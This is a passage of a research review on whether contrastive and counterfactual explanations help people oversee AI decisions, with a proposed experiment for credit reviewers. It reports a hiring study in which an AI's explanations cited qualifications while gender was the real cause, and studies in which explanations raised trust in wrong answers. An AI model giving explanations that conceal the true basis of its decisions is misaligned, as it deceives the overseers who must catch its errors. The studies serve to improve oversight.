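| Correct judgments in total | 68 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The reviewer's total improves only because she accepts more decisions, both right and wrong, which raises the total when most decisions are right. She misses 14 errors with explanations and 12 without.

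Real experiments show similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not check a language model's answers accepted more of them after seeing its reasoning or a later justification, whether or not the answers were correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from an AI's errors, as well as how confident they feel.

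### Which explanations people like

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to imagine receiving an AI decision, such as a loan refusal or a film recommendation, and to rank six explanations of it. One explanation listed all the causes, and two described similar people who had received the same decision. The other three were contrastive, with foils close to those in the loan example: another person with the opposite outcome, the same person at an earlier time, and a hypothetical version of the same person.

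Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest, including for how understandable and trustworthy it was, although they found it harder to pick out the important information in it. For the loan refusal, however, the most popular explanations were the one about a hypothetical change and the one about a successful applicant.

This mildly supports giving contrastive answers to people like Anna, but the participants' reasons are less reassuring. In written comments, 135 of them defended their rankings by naming inputs they thought should or shouldn't matter. One wrote that "income matters". Someone who ranks explanations this way will prefer one that cites income even if the lender ignored it.

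A much smaller survey shows that people's approval of an explanation may reveal little about whether it is true. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* describes a program, based partly on Hilton's theory, that explains nurses' shifts. To explain why a nurse called Howard was not on the day shift, the program put him on it and searched for the best roster with that change. The search hit its five-second limit before it had tried every roster, so the program had not established the explanation's claim that "all possible schedules" would break a rule. Of the twelve people who judged this explanation, nine said it made sense at once and three said it made sense on a second reading. Five wanted more information, but nobody was asked to test the claim.

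### Trust in a robot that makes pancakes

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied a type of software that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and plans. The initials stand for belief, desire and intention. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. If someone asks why, the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
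- It had its own card.
- A colleague's card was available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It would rather use its own card than a colleague's.
- It would rather have kitchen coffee than go to a shop.

If someone asks why the AI fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation includes only the second and fifth parts of the full one. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation hardly got longer.

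The experiment with people used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analysed the 104 responses that remained after excluding careless and inconsistent ones.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in another two, with no significant preference in the rest. Winikoff suspects that a mismatched foil explains one of the failures. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation compared this with tossing it. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. But readers may have expected the robot to wait rather than toss the pancake. Besch and Gerstenberg found that people infer a foil from what the questioner probably expected.

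Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. People rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios. That result is weak because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

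The trust result is harder to interpret because trust in the group without explanations did not differ significantly from trust in either other group. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received a full one. Full explanations may therefore have lowered trust, perhaps because they were long or complicated, and contrastive ones may not have raised it. Both systems were behaving properly, so the extra trust was deserved. But the experiment didn't test whether a contrastive explanation would have raised trust just as much in a system that was making a mistake, such as a robot about to burn the pancake.

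### Relying on a system without being able to predict it

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured several outcomes separately. They assigned 236 people to four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group received no explanations, and another received feature attributions. A third received ordinary counterfactuals, which give one specific change that would have changed the result. The fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values that would have done so. For Anna, an interval would be any income from about €46,667 upwards.

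Participants first estimated house prices while seeing the AI's prediction and explanation. Then, without any help, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction for each new house. Finally, they chose for each house whether to rely on the AI or on themselves.

| Task | Ordinary counterfactuals compared with none | Intervals compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating prices with the AI's help | no significant difference | better |
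| Predicting the AI's output | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choosing to rely on the AI | no significant difference | more often |

People who received intervals relied on the AI more but were no better at predicting its output. Röber and colleagues treat the better price estimates as a sign of understanding, but the AI's own prediction was on the screen, so people may have done better just by staying closer to it. Relying on the AI was sensible on average, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But an overseer has to know when to stop relying on it. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, which might have been a reason for caution, every group still chose the AI most of the time.

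In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped other language models predict a model's answers. People may need more practice, or a different kind of explanation, to gain as much.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with a person's likely choice

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* is the most direct test of Hilton's idea. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested Pilates. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of it. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and that it builds muscle better but Pilates does more for flexibility.

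To predict the human choice, Buçinca and colleagues first had 20 people choose exercises for five characters each, without any AI. Each of the 100 choices ranked one exercise above six others, which gave 600 comparisons. From these they learned a set of weights, w_h, for how much ordinary people care about an exercise's intensity, its benefits and the character's preferences. A second set, w_e, came from an expert in human movement. If g(x, y) describes how well exercise y suits character x on each of these points, the foil was the exercise with the highest value of

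w_h · g(x, y)

apart from the one the AI suggested. The explanation then used the points on which

w_e × [g(x, suggestion) − g(x, foil)]

was not zero. This is a weight multiplied by a difference, like the attributions for Anna against a single baseline. GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

The human weights correctly predicted 69% of the comparisons the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for guessing. The foil selected using these weights differed from the expert model's second choice in about 37% of cases. A system that uses its own runner-up as the foil, as many do, will therefore often miss the alternative people have in mind.

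The main experiment had 628 participants. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without the AI, then another five alone. The last five measured how much they had learned. The AI was right in ten of the 14 tasks.

| Group | Correct answers alone afterwards | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
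| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with a predicted choice than from one-sided explanations. They also learned more from these than from contrasts with a random choice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that a well-chosen foil matters is only suggestive. Random foils were often fairly sensible in this task, which may have narrowed the gap.

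When the system knew participants' actual choices, they learned no more than participants who saw a predicted choice, and they felt less competent and less free to decide. Perhaps people dislike hearing why they are wrong. This may be a drawback of asking overseers to state their foil.

None of the contrasts helped people resist bad advice. Accuracy with the AI was 56% for the predicted contrast and 58% for the one-sided explanation, which is not a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people with its help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who did the same tasks without it.

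The design made errors especially hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared it with a predicted foil that was also wrong. The explanation was based on the expert's weights, but the wrong suggestion was not, so the explanation described the exercises accurately but not how the suggestion was produced. An overseer's own foil will sometimes be the right decision, and the experiment does not show whether a contrast would help in that case.

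Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. The effect was about as large for a random foil as for a predicted one. A lender that chooses the comparison may therefore influence which alternative a reviewer considers.

A contrastive explanation may also fail to expose mistakes because an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" gives the case for P. Someone checking the decision also needs the case for Q. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which a language model argued both that a claim was true and that it was false. Seeing both arguments reduced people's reliance on the model's wrong answers. For Anna, such an explanation would set out what counted towards approval as well as what led to the refusal.

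### When the explanation leaves out the real cause

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested whether people would notice an AI that discriminated. Participants played hiring managers and repeatedly chose between two candidates, 20 times alone, then 20 times with an AI's recommendation, then 20 times alone again. When a man and a woman competed, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

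Half the groups also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. The explanation always named a qualification on which the rejected candidate scored lower, and never mentioned gender. It was false, because the software recommended the candidate of the favoured gender regardless of the scores. The explanation would have failed the intervention test, but participants had no way to run it.

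Kuhl and Bush asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the AI, and only eight of the 294 whose responses they kept reported any systematic bias. The question was optional, so a few more may have noticed a bias without reporting it. Explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or how much they trusted it.

The explanations did seem to affect what people did afterwards. Among 130 participants who judged pairs of equally qualified candidates before and after using the AI, those without explanations moved towards the gender it had favoured, while those with explanations moved towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people uneasy about the AI's preferences without their realising why. If so, the unease came too late for them to correct the AI's recommendations, and it replaced a bias towards one gender with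 a bias towards the other.

### Evidence from professionals

Nearly all these participants were members of the public working through invented cases. No experiment appears to have tested contrastive answers on professional auditors or reviewers of AI decisions. In the closest study, by Lee and Chew, seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to assess how well stroke survivors moved. The study compared counterfactual explanations with feature attributions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Kuhl and Bush report that the counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. This is the outcome an overseer needs, but seven therapists are too few to show much about professionals.

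Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to recognise AI bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The paper doesn't describe these explanations as contrastive, so contrastive ones might have helped more.

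Researchers could also recruit auditors and vary the foil in the explanations they receive. In a similar study, *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) examined whether the amount of specific detail in a specialist's explanation affects how far financial auditors rely on it.

### An experiment that would test the premise

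Such an experiment could give professional credit reviewers a written lending policy and 60 applications, each with a model's decision. The model should have about 30 inputs, so that reviewers could read the whole calculation, but only slowly. The experimenters would plant errors in 20 of the decisions and tell the reviewers only that some might be wrong. Each reviewer would join one of five groups.

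| Group | What reviewers see with each decision |
|---|---|
| Decision only | No explanation |
| Full | The whole calculation |
| Default foil | What separates the applicant from a typical one |
| Own foil | What separates the applicant from an alternative the reviewer names |
| Own foil and fixed check | The same, plus the result for an identical applicant with an unflagged postcode |

Reviewers in all five groups should name an alternative before seeing any explanation. Otherwise, the groups whose explanations address the reviewer's own foil might do better because naming it made them stop and think, not because of the answer they received. Having everyone name an alternative would also show how often the default foil matches the one a reviewer has in mind.

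The main measure should be

D = share of wrong decisions overturned − share of right decisions overturned

D is zero for a reviewer who accepts everything or overturns everything. In the invented example of 100 decisions, D is 40% − 25% = 15 points without explanations and 30% − 15% = 15 points with them. The reviewer's total rose by six with explanations, but she was no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Trust, time taken and success at predicting new decisions would also be worth recording, but gains in these wouldn't make up for a failure to improve D.

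If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 63 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. The total of 315 reviewers would be expensive, but the diagnosis experiment included more clinicians than that.

The planted errors should be of two kinds. In ten cases, the model would make a mistake about the particular applicant, such as counting a missed payment that the file shows was the bank's fault. In the other ten, the postcode flag would change the decision, although the policy forbids using it. Contrastive answers should help with the missed payment, because they direct the reviewer to the one entry worth checking. They may do harm in the postcode cases if the foil has the same flag, because they give an innocent reason for a decision the reviewer might otherwise question.
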